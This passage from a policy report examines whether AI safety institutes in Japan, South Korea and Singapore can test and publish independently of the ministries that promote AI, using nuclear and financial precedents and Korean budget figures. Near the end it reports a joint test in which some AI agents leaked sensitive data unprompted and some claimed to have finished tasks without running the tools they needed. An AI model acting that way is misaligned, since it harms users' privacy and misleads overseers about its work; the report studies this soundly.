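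The conflict between regulating drilling and encouraging it is the one that resembles the AI institutes' position. The government had combined leasing and regulation in 1982 because two separate agencies had coordinated them badly. On this conflict, Carrigan conceded that the agency's structure had created conditions in which development could override safety, but attributed its emphasis on development mainly to pressure from politicians and to public opinion. This is a serious objection to expecting much from moving an AI institute to a different host. If a president and a parliament want national AI champions, an institute under the interior ministry or the cabinet office will face that pressure too. Moving it would remove only the pressure from the host and its ministry.

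The US Federal Reserve illustrates a different kind of conflict. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics argued that a central bank that also supervises banks might set monetary policy to protect struggling banks and hide its own failures as a supervisor. This conflict comes from a wish to avoid embarrassment, not from a shortage of effort, and it would apply to any ministry that picks AI developers and then oversees the body that tests their models. Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve but moved consumer protection to a new bureau. That bureau was formally part of the Federal Reserve, but the president appointed its director, and the central bank's board could not review its rules or its budget. The law can evidently place one institution inside another without giving the host control over it.

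### Fukushima and the ministry that promoted nuclear power

Nuclear power offers the closest precedents, and two of them involve the same ministries or their predecessors. The earliest well-known split came in 1974, when the US Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and overseen its safety, into a regulator and a research and development agency.

Japan took much longer to separate promotion from regulation. From 2001 the safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of METI, which also promoted nuclear power. A Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office gave advice from outside the ministry. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down.

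Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, published in July 2012, called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The commission found that the regulators had no real independence from the ministry that promoted nuclear energy or from the companies they regulated. It also described regulatory capture, in which the regulators deferred to the operators because the operators knew more than they did, and let them put off new safety rules. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) reports that the commission also described a "manipulative management culture" at TEPCO, which had great influence over its regulators and then shifted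 responsibility onto them.

*Lessons From Fukushima* compared four of the other inquiries and found that they differed in their interpretations and in their degree of criticism. Later evidence, from criminal trials between 2017 and 2019, points more towards TEPCO. Okuyama recounts that the government tightened its earthquake safety guide in 2006, and NISA asked operators to check their existing plants against it, including for tsunamis. TEPCO's civil engineers concluded that they had to take account of an official 2002 forecast, which allowed for a great tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant stood at 10 metres.

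The engineers began to plan a breakwater and a sea wall. On 31 July 2008 a senior executive, Sakae Muto, decided to keep the existing assumptions and ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for more research. The engineering group's manager, Makoto Takao, told the court, "I lost heart". Another manager saw the decision as "buying time". In 2009 the group proposed a cross-sectional team on tsunami defences within the nuclear asset management department, but the company also rejected that.

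These events weaken any claim that METI's structure alone caused the disaster, since TEPCO decided to wait. They don't excuse the regulator, which had asked for the checks in 2006 and still had not secured adequate defences by 2011. In one respect, the engineers' experience is a better parallel for an AI safety institute than NISA's, because they were a technical unit inside a larger organisation and could measure a danger but not order anyone to act on it. Their measurement was sound, but their superiors had other priorities, and the public learned of the warning's full history only years after the accident.

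In August 2011 Japan's government announced that it would merge NISA with the Nuclear Safety Commission and put the new body under the Environment Ministry. Parliament went further the following year and created an independent commission, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced NISA in September 2012. The law also restricted the authority's staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. METI remained in charge of energy policy but no longer oversaw nuclear safety. As Carrigan observed of such reforms, they are evidence that politicians believed structure mattered, but not that it caused the accident.

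South Korea made a similar change in 2011, the year of the accident. Until then its science ministry, a predecessor of today's MSIT, both supported nuclear research and regulated nuclear safety. In October the government moved safety regulation to a new Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, which reported to the president. The conflict was milder than the one inside METI because another ministry was responsible for the power stations, but the government still judged it worth removing.

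Both countries took responsibility for nuclear safety away from a ministry in 2011 or 2012, then put AI safety under that same ministry or its successor in 2024. Officials could point out that the two jobs differ in important ways.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

NISA licensed and inspected plants, so its leniency could directly keep a dangerous reactor running. An AI safety institute only tests and advises, so a model it treats too gently would have gone on sale anyway. The harm is that other people don't learn what a stricter test would have shown. Other testers can make up for some of that failure. Universities, companies and foreign institutes can examine a model once it is public, whereas nobody could inspect Fukushima Daiichi without TEPCO's consent. This protection is weakest before release, when only people the developer admits can see the model.

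The nuclear comparison holds better for the causes of weak oversight than for its consequences. Severe accidents are rare in both fields, so years of neglect can look like success. The Diet commission's point about expertise also applies, because an institute with about 30 staff, testing products that their developers understand far better, will depend on those developers for explanations as well as access. Official standards can also give false comfort. Okuyama cites an earlier independent inquiry which found that national nuclear policy had let power companies excuse themselves by saying they had met the government's standards. An AI company could excuse itself in the same way by citing a good result from a public institute, particularly if the tests were narrow.

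In South Korea, MSIT is a closer counterpart to NISA than the institute is. It both promotes and regulates AI, much as METI did with nuclear power before 2012, though its powers are far weaker than a nuclear regulator's. Japan and Singapore have no equally close parallel, because neither has given its promoting body comparable legal powers over AI.

### Three predictions

If dual mandates work as the theory suggests, the institutes should have less money than similar bodies with other hosts, and their share should shrink as spending on promotion grows. In the example, when the two tasks compete, a stronger reward for promotion reduces safety effort unless it is already zero. A small budget alone would be weak evidence, because training a model costs far more than testing one. Stronger evidence would be an institute whose funding stayed flat while its ministry's AI budget multiplied, especially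 if institutes elsewhere were growing. If an institute's funding grew steadily in step with spending on promotion, that would count against the theory.

Another prediction is that an institute will soften or withhold findings about its ministry's own projects. The clearest test is a state-backed model, developed with money, chips or data from a government programme. Outsiders cannot read withheld reports, but they can list the tests that officials say took place and check which results were published, how soon, and whether they named the model. They can then compare this record with the institute's reports on foreign models. Confidentiality agreements and genuine security risks may explain some gaps. A prompt, detailed and damaging report on a model that the ministry had paid for would be strong evidence against the prediction.

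An institute that depends on a promotion body also has reason to present safety as something that helps companies compete, because work that serves promotion tends to survive a dual mandate. Its laws, plans and mission statements should therefore mention competitiveness, market access and adoption more than those of institutes with other hosts, and severe risks less. Wording alone is weak evidence, since a director may talk about exports to win money for research on dangerous capabilities. The evidence is stronger if the institute's projects match its wording, with many guides that help companies sell their products and few tests that could give a company reason to delay one.

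## Do the institutes get less money because of where they sit?

South Korea offers the clearest comparison, because one ministry, MSIT, budgets for both building AI and checking it. In October 2026 Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker in the governing Democratic Party, used MSIT data to sort the ministry's planned AI spending for 2027 into categories. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that MSIT planned to spend ₩6.149 trillion (about $4.2 billion) on performance and infrastructure, which covers model development, computing and data. That was 224 times the ₩27.4 billion (about $19 million) planned for safety and trust, which covers safety evaluation, red teaming, responses to deepfakes and work on ethics.

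MSIT's 2023 budget had nothing that counted as safety and trust. In 2024, the year the safety institute opened, the ratio was 36 to 1.

### How the gap grew

In Lee Ju-hee's figures, funding for performance and infrastructure would grow by 116% from 2026 to 2027, and funding for safety and trust by about 36%. Dividing the 2027 sums by 2.16 and 1.36 gives the 2026 amounts.

| | 2026 (implied) | 2027 draft | Increase |
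|---|---|---|---|
| Performance and infrastructure | ₩2.85 trillion | ₩6.149 trillion | ₩3.30 trillion |
| Safety and trust | ₩20.1 billion | ₩27.4 billion | ₩7.3 billion |
| Ratio | about 141 to 1 | 224 to 1 | about 455 to 1 |

Safety and trust got more money, but only about ₩2 of every extra ₩1,000 that MSIT planned to spend across the two categories.

The ratio rose almost fourfold between 2024 and 2026, then by another 59% in the 2027 draft, so most of the widening came before the processor purchase that dominates the new figures. MSIT set aside ₩3.85 trillion to buy 10,000 chips in the class of Nvidia's coming Vera Rubin generation, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). At ₩385 million per chip, the entire safety-and-trust budget would buy 71.

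Without the chip purchase, the 2027 ratio would be about 84 to 1. The 2026 figure probably includes processors too, so a fair comparison would have to leave them out of both years. The 84 to 1 ratio therefore doesn't show that safety's share would otherwise have grown since 2026.

Keeping the ratio at 141 to 1 would have required a safety-and-trust budget of about ₩43.5 billion. The extra ₩16 billion is 0.4% of the cost of the new chips. The ministry could have afforded that, so the widening gap seems to reflect its priorities more than a shortage of money.

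### What counts as safety?

The ratio depends on two categories that Lee Ju-hee's office chose. They leave out about ₩3.25 trillion, a third of the ₩9.43 trillion for AI in MSIT's ₩29.65 trillion draft budget. The ministry uses different headings, including ₩1.86 trillion for AI services and their use, and ₩1.17 trillion for an "AI inclusive society", which covers things like new graduate schools.

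Some work that reduces risks is funded under budget headings that sound like promotion. MSIT's ₩5.59 trillion for world-class models and technology includes AI models specialised in security and tools to detect hacking by AI. Some research on deepfake crime is funded outside the AI budget, under a heading for balanced growth.

In September, another Democratic lawmaker, Lee Hoon-ki, compared MSIT's spending on hacking response with its 2026 AI budget of just over ₩5 trillion. The spending equalled 1.6% of that budget, as 강 (2026) reported in *과기정통부, AI 예산 5조…해킹 대응 예산은 고작 1.6%*, or roughly ₩80 billion. This is four times the implied safety-and-trust budget for the same year. Counting hacking response as safety spending too would lower the 2026 ratio from 141 to 1 to about 28 to 1.

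Lee Ju-hee's narrower category seems better for judging the safety institute, since much of the work against hacking protects ordinary networks. It would be unwise to rely heavily on the number 224, but the trend is more reliable. If the office sorted programmes the same way each year, the gap grew more than sixfold in three years, even if a different definition would have made it smaller in every year.

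### What the National Assembly changed

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. 박 (2026) reports in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* that MSIT received ₩29.729 trillion, a net ₩81.5 billion more than in the draft. AI funding stayed at ₩9.4 trillion, including ₩4.6 trillion for processors, data and specialists to build a top-ranking Korean model. 박 gives no total for safety and trust.

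They do give a rough lower limit for the ratio, however. If the entire net increase in MSIT's budget had gone to safety and trust, and performance and infrastructure had stayed the same, the ratio would still be about 56 to 1. The true ratio is probably much closer to 224 to 1. The Assembly could have moved money between programmes without changing the totals, but the parties mainly disagreed over a new fund for future industries and other needs.

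Safety also had little support among those who commented on the result. In *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, 김 (2026) quoted five people from companies, universities and a trade association. They wanted the government to buy Korean AI services, share processors with small firms and support young researchers. One professor listed liability for AI errors and algorithmic transparency among the problems to solve, but nobody asked for more money for safety testing. One chief executive wanted the government to judge its AI budget by how many companies had grown and how much economic value they had created. A ministry can count those results, and rewarding them would pull effort away from safety, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

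The South Korean government may yet provide more. At the parliamentary audit in October, ruling-party lawmaker Lee Ju-hee asked whether it was only accelerating AI, and MSIT promised to announce safety measures in December, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

### Six evaluators and five servers

The Korean institute's budget was ₩8.9 billion in 2026, or about $6 million. Even if all of that counts as safety and trust, it is less than half of that category's total, so neither the 224 to 1 ratio nor the 36% increase applies to the institute alone.

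*AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) reports details of the institute's resources that a third Democratic lawmaker, Lee Jeong-heon, obtained from MSIT and the institute. The institute's evaluation office had seven people, one of whom dealt with law and norms. The other six tested whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or gave out dangerous biological information, and whether users could get around the models' safeguards. The institute had five GPU servers, two of them rented from a private cloud company.

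Lee Jeong-heon's office said this was too little to properly test the largest models, those with a trillion or more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A rough calculation supports this. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A common type of server has eight processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in all. If the institute's five servers are of that type, each copy of the model would need two of them, so the institute could run only two copies at once. Testers need to try thousands of attacks, and the number of copies limits how many they can try in a week.

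The shortage matters less for models that companies run on their own machines, because the institute can test those over the internet. It matters most for models that anyone can download, and for versions without safeguards, which testers use to find out what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards. MSIT, the institute's ministry, is paying for the Korean foundation model and wants it to be open source, so the institute will need its own computing to test it.

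An industry-promotion ministry ought to be a useful sponsor here. MSIT could lend the institute 100 of the 10,000 new chips, or 1% of the purchase, and the loan would not have to appear in any safety budget. If the institute's servers have eight chips each, 100 would be more than twice as many as it has now. None of the published plans for the chips mentions such a loan.

*Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the director of South Korea's institute, Kim Myung-joo, expected "sharply increased funding" for 2026 and planned to use it to expand testing. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, which predicts a flat budget. The fairer conclusion for South Korea is that safety funding has grown from almost nothing, but much more slowly than the spending around it.

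### Japan: an order from above

Japan's figures suggest a different answer. METI was already spending heavily on Rapidus, and the draft national budget for fiscal 2026 put large public sums into both chipmaking and AI models, as Kwaak (2026) noted in *Japan doubles down on high-risk AI infrastructure bets amid long odds*. The government still decided that the safety institute should grow quickly.

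In December 2025, a draft of Japan's first national AI plan called for "immediately" doubling the institute's staff of roughly 30, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December, according to Hogan Lovells' *Post Election Japan*. Takaichi's longer-term target is 200 staff.

The office of South Korean lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon used similar numbers for Japan, with 31 staff in September 2026, 60 by the end of the year and 200 eventually. It also reported that a supplementary budget, passed during the financial year, had raised Japan's "related" spending to more than ₩80 billion (about $54 million). That would be nine times the Korean institute's budget. But the figure doesn't come from Japan's own budget papers, and "related" spending may cover more than the institute, so it is safer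 to treat it as a sign of scale than as the institute's budget.

If the Korean figure of 31 staff was up to date, the planned "immediate" doubling had added almost nobody after nine months. Money was probably less of an obstacle than the pay limits and shortage of specialists that the institute blames. A supplementary budget is also better suited to buying equipment and hiring contractors for a year than to creating permanent jobs.

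MSIT has also had trouble hiring for one of its own promotional projects. In 2026 it set up a unit to build public AI services and advertised 26 posts for specialists from the private sector. Eleven people passed the selection, but four withdrew and the unit expected to hire seven, as 서 (2026) reported in *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*. For 23 of the posts, the usual salary ceiling was below ₩100 million, while AI staff at large companies could earn ₩200 million with bonuses. Doubling a safety institute's budget would not raise salary ceilings like these.

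In Japan, being inside IPA has not stopped politicians from wanting a larger institute. The push came from above METI, from the prime minister and the governing party. This fits Carrigan's view of the Minerals Management Service, that political pressure can matter more than structure, though in Japan the pressure favours safety. The institute's growth therefore depends on a particular prime minister's attention, and METI would have less reason to continue it if that attention moved elsewhere.

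A Japanese version of the 224 to 1 ratio would be hard to interpret. Much of METI's money goes to one chipmaker, and MSIT funds nothing comparable, so the ratio would look very lopsided even if Japan's institute had all the testers and computers it could use.

### Singapore: a grant older than the institute

Singapore's S$50 million grant for the Digital Trust Centre began on 1 October 2022, nineteen months before the government designated the centre as its safety institute. Officials therefore set the sum without knowing the centre would take on this role. The centre gives no end date for the grant and mentions no renewal.

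The centre has not said how long the grant lasts, so its yearly average is uncertain. If the grant has been the two bodies' only support for the centre since the centre began, and it lasts at least until December 2026, it averages at most about S$12 million a year. The grant also supports the centre's other work, so the safety institute's share must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

In January 2026 Singapore's government announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research through 2030. The Nation Thailand's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) listed "responsible AI" and AI systems that use fewer resources among the priorities, but gave no amount for either. Responsible AI usually includes fairness and explainability as well as dangerous capabilities, so even a published figure for it would not show how much went to safety testing. Earlier commitments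 included S$500 million for high-performance computing and more than S$500 million for AI Singapore, a national research programme.

The gap between funding for promotion and safety seems narrower in Singapore than in South Korea, though the evidence is thin. AI Singapore's language model for the region, SEA-LION, had S$70 million in funding, 1.4 times the DTC's grant. Singapore adapts existing models for local languages, which is much cheaper than trying to build one of the world's best. The recent version of SEA-LION, for example, starts from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. A smaller ratio in Singapore might therefore reflect more modest industrial ambitions and be weak evidence of its commitment to safety.

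### Where a request can shrink

To see whether the host is responsible for a small budget, it helps to follow a request for money. In South Korea, where ETRI lists the institute beside its research laboratories and regional divisions, a request for more evaluators would normally pass through these stages:

1. The institute asks ETRI, where its request competes with those of the other laboratories.
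2. ETRI asks MSIT, which compares the request with its plans for models, chips and everything else.
3. MSIT sends its budget request to the Ministry of Planning and Budget, which decides what goes into the government's draft.
4. The cabinet approves the draft (on 1 September in 2026) and sends it to the National Assembly, which can cut it or, with the government's consent, add to it.

MSIT has unusual influence over research money because its science and technology innovation office allocates the government's main research budget. In the 2027 draft, that budget was ₩33.8 trillion of the ₩39.5 trillion total, according to *내년 정부 R&D 예산 39조5000억, 올해보다 11.2%↑* (정, 2026). If the institute's money comes from this budget, which is likely for a unit of a state laboratory, the promoting ministry judges its request twice before any outsider sees it, first as the institute's sponsor and then as the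 office that allocates research funds.

A request can still fail at the next stage, when the government sets priorities for its draft budget. MSIT, the promoting ministry, asked for money to reduce risks by running a new centre for finding software vulnerabilities at the Korea Internet & Security Agency, but the request was dropped at that stage. In a dispute over this in October 2026, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said he would try to get the money with the Assembly's help, as 안 and 서 (2026) reported in *"AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼" 지적에 배경훈 부총리 "확보 노력"*. A different ministry would also have needed the budget ministry's approval for the centre.

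The frontier AI project began very differently. At the same audit, Bae said he had proposed the roughly ₩4.6 trillion project himself and discussed it with the budget authorities and the president's office, according to *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* (서, 2026). Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, demanded records of who had decided on it. Bae replied that the project was still at the idea stage and that some minutes were not ready.

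Bae's choice to put a frontier model first is the best evidence that the sponsoring ministry matters, because a minister can personally promote only a few projects. MSIT can ask for safety money and still do little to defend it when the budget ministry makes cuts. A minister responsible only for safety would have had no frontier model to put first, but would also have had less influence with the president's office and might have failed to protect the money anyway.

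Small projects are vulnerable at every stage of the budget, whether or not they concern safety. The government's 2027 draft also left out ₩3 billion for a planned research centre on AI in education under the education ministry, as 박 (2026) reported in *AI 시대 교육 '백년지대계' 연구 예산 전액 삭감*. In the Assembly, the opposition tried to cut all ₩6.8 billion for MSIT's public-services unit, the one that could not fill its posts, and a budget subcommittee put off its decision. The unit promotes the use of AI, and its budget is not much smaller than the safety institute's. Being small and new may put an institute at risk as much as working on safety does.

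In Japan, the institute's secretariat sends its regular budget request to IPA and METI, and it then goes to the Ministry of Finance, the cabinet and the Diet. IPA and METI can both reduce the request before it reaches the Ministry of Finance. The institute can also ask for money from the Cabinet Office's funds for cross-government projects, although METI and IPA still handle the payments.

Singapore's centre has a multi-year grant, so it doesn't have to defend its whole budget every autumn. The main risk comes when the grant ends and IMDA has to decide whether safety research deserves renewed funding. However, the National Research Foundation, which promotes research rather than one industry, could again share the cost.

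### What can a spending ratio prove?

The ratio of spending on models and chips to spending on testing can rise without any change in the testing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a good testing programme for South Korea costs ₩50 billion a year. If MSIT spends ₩2 trillion on models and chips, the ratio is 40 to 1. If it then spends ₩10 trillion, the ratio rises to 200 to 1, although the testing is just as good. Cancelling the chips would lower the ratio without making anyone safer.

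The example assumes that the cost of testing stays the same, which is only partly true. A larger model needs more computing to test, and a more capable one has more ways to cause harm. If more companies have new processors, there will also be more models to examine. Testing budgets should therefore grow as a country builds more AI, but there is no reason for them to grow at the same rate as spending on chips. The ratio's rise from 36 to 224 in three years is a reason to look more closely at the testing, but it doesn't show on its own that the testing is inadequate.

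The institute's staff and server numbers are stronger evidence of underfunding than the ratio is, and they would be worrying even if MSIT spent nothing on promotion. Six people have to cover cyberattacks, biological risks and ways around safeguards, for both Korean and foreign models. If two worked on each subject, one resignation would halve the institute's capacity in that subject. With five servers, they cannot run many tests on the largest open models at once.

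They still don't show that the host caused the underfunding. Showing that would require knowing what the institute asked for each year and how much of it remained after ETRI, MSIT, the budget ministry and the Assembly had each dealt with the request. If most of the cuts came inside ETRI or MSIT, critics of the arrangement would have a strong case. If MSIT passed on the full request and the budget ministry reduced it, moving the institute to a new host would do little good. The institute might also have asked for very little because its managers knew what their ministry wanted to hear, in which case the records would show no cuts. Korean lawmakers have already obtained the number of evaluators and servers from MSIT, so they could ask for the institute's original budget requests too.

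## Can an institute report bad results about models its own ministry paid for?

An institute can have enough money to test a model and still be unable to publish the results. South Korea is the best place to look for this problem because MSIT pays for Korean models and oversees the people who test their safety. There is no public evidence that the ministry has suppressed a safety result. But by August 2026 South Korea's institute had published no safety score for any of the models the ministry funds, and no known rule would protect the institute if it tried to publish a bad one.

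### Independence on paper

Five questions give a rough measure of an institute's independence. Is it a legal person, able to own property and sign contracts in its own name? Does it have its own budget line? Can it hire its own staff? Is its director safe from dismissal by the sponsoring ministry? Can it publish without anyone's approval?

| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | No; the secretariat is part of IPA | No; part of ETRI | No; a university centre holds the title |
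| Own budget line | Not established; some money comes inside IPA's operating grant | A known sum, but ETRI and MSIT handle the request | No; shares the centre's grant |
| Power to hire | No; IPA employs the secretariat | No; ETRI recruits | Not established |
| Protected director | No known protection | No known protection | No known protection |
| Right to publish | Not established | Not established; companies can refuse | Not established |

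South Korea has the clearest law, but it lets the science minister choose the institute, so a minister who disliked the findings could presumably designate another body. None of the three institutes is known to have protection like that of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau inside the US Federal Reserve.

The Korean institute sometimes acts in its own name. On 17 June 2026 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI on methods for testing high-risk areas. But MSIT signed the corresponding agreements with Google DeepMind in April and with Anthropic on 18 June, as 이나연 (2026) of ZDNet Korea reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다*. MSIT, which wants Korean models to compete with those of all three companies, therefore also negotiates safety cooperation with two of them.

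It is harder to find out who appoints the directors. The Korea AI Safety Institute's organisation page shows a director at the top but does not list an appointing authority, term of office or grounds for dismissal. The Singapore AI Safety Institute does not name a director on its page about itself. Neither page shows whether the director also works for a company.

Slides that the Japan AI Safety Institute published in July 2026 list its director, Akiko Murakami, as chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Japan and, since 2025, group chief data officer of its parent, Sompo Holdings. The slides don't show who appointed her or who could end the appointment.

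Murakami's company posts create less of a conflict than a job at an AI developer would, because Sompo's interest in the tests is mainly that of a customer. His outside salary may even help, since it makes it easier for him to risk annoying METI. The bigger problem is probably time. Because he has other jobs, much of the daily work presumably falls to the three deputies, and one of them, Kenji Hiramoto, was also running a centre inside IPA in 2024.

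None of the three countries has a published rule that establishes who approves reports. Japan's institute reports its results to the Cabinet Office's council, but the slides do not show whether it asks the council's permission before publishing. Singapore may have the best informal protection, since university researchers usually expect to publish their work. That custom would offer less protection in joint tests with foreign institutes, because IMDA manages those relationships.

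Of the five, the right to publish matters most here. If reports needed a minister's signature, the minister could block bad results even from a separate agency with its own staff and money. A small unit inside a state laboratory could report them freely if the law guaranteed publication and protected the director who ordered it.

### How South Korea chooses its national models

South Korea's Independent AI Foundation Model project, often shortened to *dokpamo* in Korean, is a contest. MSIT chose five teams in 2025. It gives teams access to processors and drops some of them after each stage. The original aim was to reach 95% of the performance of the world's best models.

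Four teams competed in the second stage: SK Telecom, LG AI Research and two smaller companies, Upstage and Motif Technologies. Motif had joined late, through a play-off. On 18 August 2026 MSIT announced that Motif had been eliminated, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). The third stage is meant to reduce the remaining three teams to two.

MSIT scored the teams out of 100. The largest part, 35 points, came from ten outside experts: five academics, three people from industry and two from research bodies. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reported that the experts judged each team's strategy, results and likely contribution to Korean AI. Another 25 points came from 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public, who all tried the models.

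The remaining 40 points came from two benchmarks. The American company Artificial Analysis ran one, its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. A Korean public body, the National Information Society Agency (NIA), ran the other.

| | Maximum | Best score | Average | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 9.48 | 11.9 |
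| NIA benchmark | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 13.05 | 12.7 |
| Experts | 35 | 29.5 (LG) | 28.75 | 27.1 |
| Start-up heads | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 10.53 | 8.4 |
| Public | 10 | 7.6 (LG) | 7.03 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 (SK Telecom) | 68.8 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best raw score on the international index, 47 against LG's 31, but that 16-point lead was worth only about 4 points in the contest. Motif then scored 5 points below the leading team on the user evaluation. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, acknowledged Motif's benchmark result but said its model had rated lower for usability (정, 2026, *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*).

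### Could a safety failure have cost a team its place?

Safety appears by name only once in the scoring, as one of seven areas in the NIA benchmark. The other six are mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability, Korean and following instructions, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026).

If the seven areas count equally, safety is worth 15 ÷ 7, or about 2.1 points out of 100. LG came third with 69.0 points, 3.2 ahead of Motif, so it would still have advanced with a zero for safety. Motif would still have trailed LG with full marks on the whole NIA benchmark, which would have raised its score to only 68.1.

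The weights may not be equal, but with Motif's score unchanged, safety would have had to make up more than a fifth of the NIA benchmark for LG to lose its place by failing the safety portion completely.

Adding points is also a poor way to handle severe risks, because a team with a dangerous model can make up the lost points with a pleasant interface. A minimum safety score would prevent that. The experts applied a minimum standard for "independence", meaning whether a team had really developed its own model, but the published criteria include none for safety.

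They also include no item for the safety institute's own work. The director, Kim Myung-joo, mentioned the institute's evaluation of the project's models in the November interview, but 김's report gives no dates, test items or results. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists, among the institute's general priorities, models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could get around human oversight, so the institute might have looked for these abilities in the project's models.

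The findings may have reached the contest indirectly, through the NIA benchmark or the experts. Money Today reported that LG's team won credit for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI, so the judges considered the subject. Still, no public evidence connects the institute's findings to the choice of teams, and under the scoring system they could have had little effect on it.

It is also unclear when the institute tested the state-backed models. On 6 August, MSIT said that the institute had tested 42 Korean and foreign models, none of them before release (Money Today, *Can't verify safety before launch?*, 2026). If that count was complete, the institute tested the state-backed models either after their release or after 6 August. South Korea's government has no legal channel for inspecting a private company's model before release, but it hardly needs one for the state-backed models, because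 MSIT could make an early safety test a condition of receiving processors.

### Nine days of withheld scores

MSIT's handling of the performance results gives some idea of how it treats awkward information about its own project. On 18 August it named the three winners but did not publish the scores or the leader in each category. It said publicity after the first stage had given the leading companies more recognition than their scores justified and might have stigmatised the others.

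Critics replied that the public was paying for the project. On 20 August MSIT published the best score in each category, but not the totals. It said it had decided how much to disclose by weighing the direct and indirect effects on companies against fairness and transparency. Motif then objected to the result and demanded the detailed scores, and MSIT released them all on the evening of 27 August. In *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, 이승현 (2026), an adjunct professor at Gachon University, describes the dispute and gives a total score for each benchmark but no separate score for safety.

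A ministry that wants its companies to grow has good reason to worry about stigma. But it would be dangerous for the ministry to let that worry determine what the public learns about safety, because users most need the results that are most likely to hurt a company.

The scores came out because Motif, which had lost, wanted them published. It could point to the best benchmark result and ask why it had been beaten. No team has a similar reason to demand the safety results, because a losing team gains nothing from seeing them if safety doesn't decide who stays in the contest.

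By contrast, an outside company, Artificial Analysis, put out a bad result for a named state-backed model while the contest was still open. MSIT had commissioned the company to test the models, and the scores were public by 13 August, five days before the ministry announced the winners. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (서, 2026) reports that LG, which had led the first stage's benchmarks with 33.6 points out of 40, came last of the four in the new tests.

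Outside testers have their own weaknesses. 이승현 pointed out that Artificial Analysis sells custom benchmarking to companies, and that Motif had bought a dataset related to the index. Motif denied training its model to raise the score, and nobody has established any cheating. The episode gives testers a fair reason to withhold their exact questions, but not the scores.

MSIT also published unfavourable results itself, which counts against any simple claim that the ministry hides its models' failings. At the August briefing, it compared Motif's 47 points with 63 for Claude Opus, 62 for Fable 5 and 61 for GPT 5.6. Motif would have needed more than 57 points to meet the 95% target.

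But Ryu used the gap to argue that the government should change its plan and concentrate its processors on one developer instead of sharing them among several. Two months later the science minister was defending a ₩4.6 trillion frontier project. MSIT's openness about performance is only weak evidence of how it would treat a bad safety result, because evidence that Korean models are too weak supports more spending on them, whereas evidence that one is unsafe would support delaying it.

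### Names or scores, but rarely both

For its first year the Korean institute published almost none of its test results. Its record since then has three main entries.

| Date | What came out | Models named? | Scores given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Test of Kakao's Kanana model | Yes | Yes, and favourable |
| May 2026 | List of 42 models tested | Yes | No |
| June 2026 | Agent test with Singapore | No | Yes |

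The Kakao test was a joint effort with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body. MSIT announced the results, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Kanana Essence 1.5 scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. Both foreign models dated from 2024, so the comparison did not include the best models available.

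The list covered 42 models tested from January 2025 to April 2026, or about two and a half a month. It gave each model's name and what the institute had tested it for, but not whether the model had done well. The list also ends too early to show whether the institute tested the versions that competed in August.

The Korean institute posted the joint report with Singapore on 15 June 2026. The two institutes had given AI agents routine tasks that involved sensitive data. Some agents looked up, passed on or disclosed information they should have protected, even though no one was attacking them or telling them to do harm. Agents that did the tasks well did not necessarily keep the data safe. Some agents also claimed to have finished tasks when they had not run the tools they needed.

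이나연 described this report as effectively the institute's first with detailed figures and recommendations. The findings are unfavourable, so the institute can evidently publish bad results. But it called the models A, B and C, so a company choosing an agent cannot tell which one to avoid.

Kakao, a Korean company whose results were good, was the only one whose name and scores appeared together. Three entries are too few to prove a pattern, and Kakao's model was not part of the state-backed project. The entries do match what one would expect if someone were filtering out bad results, but they don't show who would be doing it.

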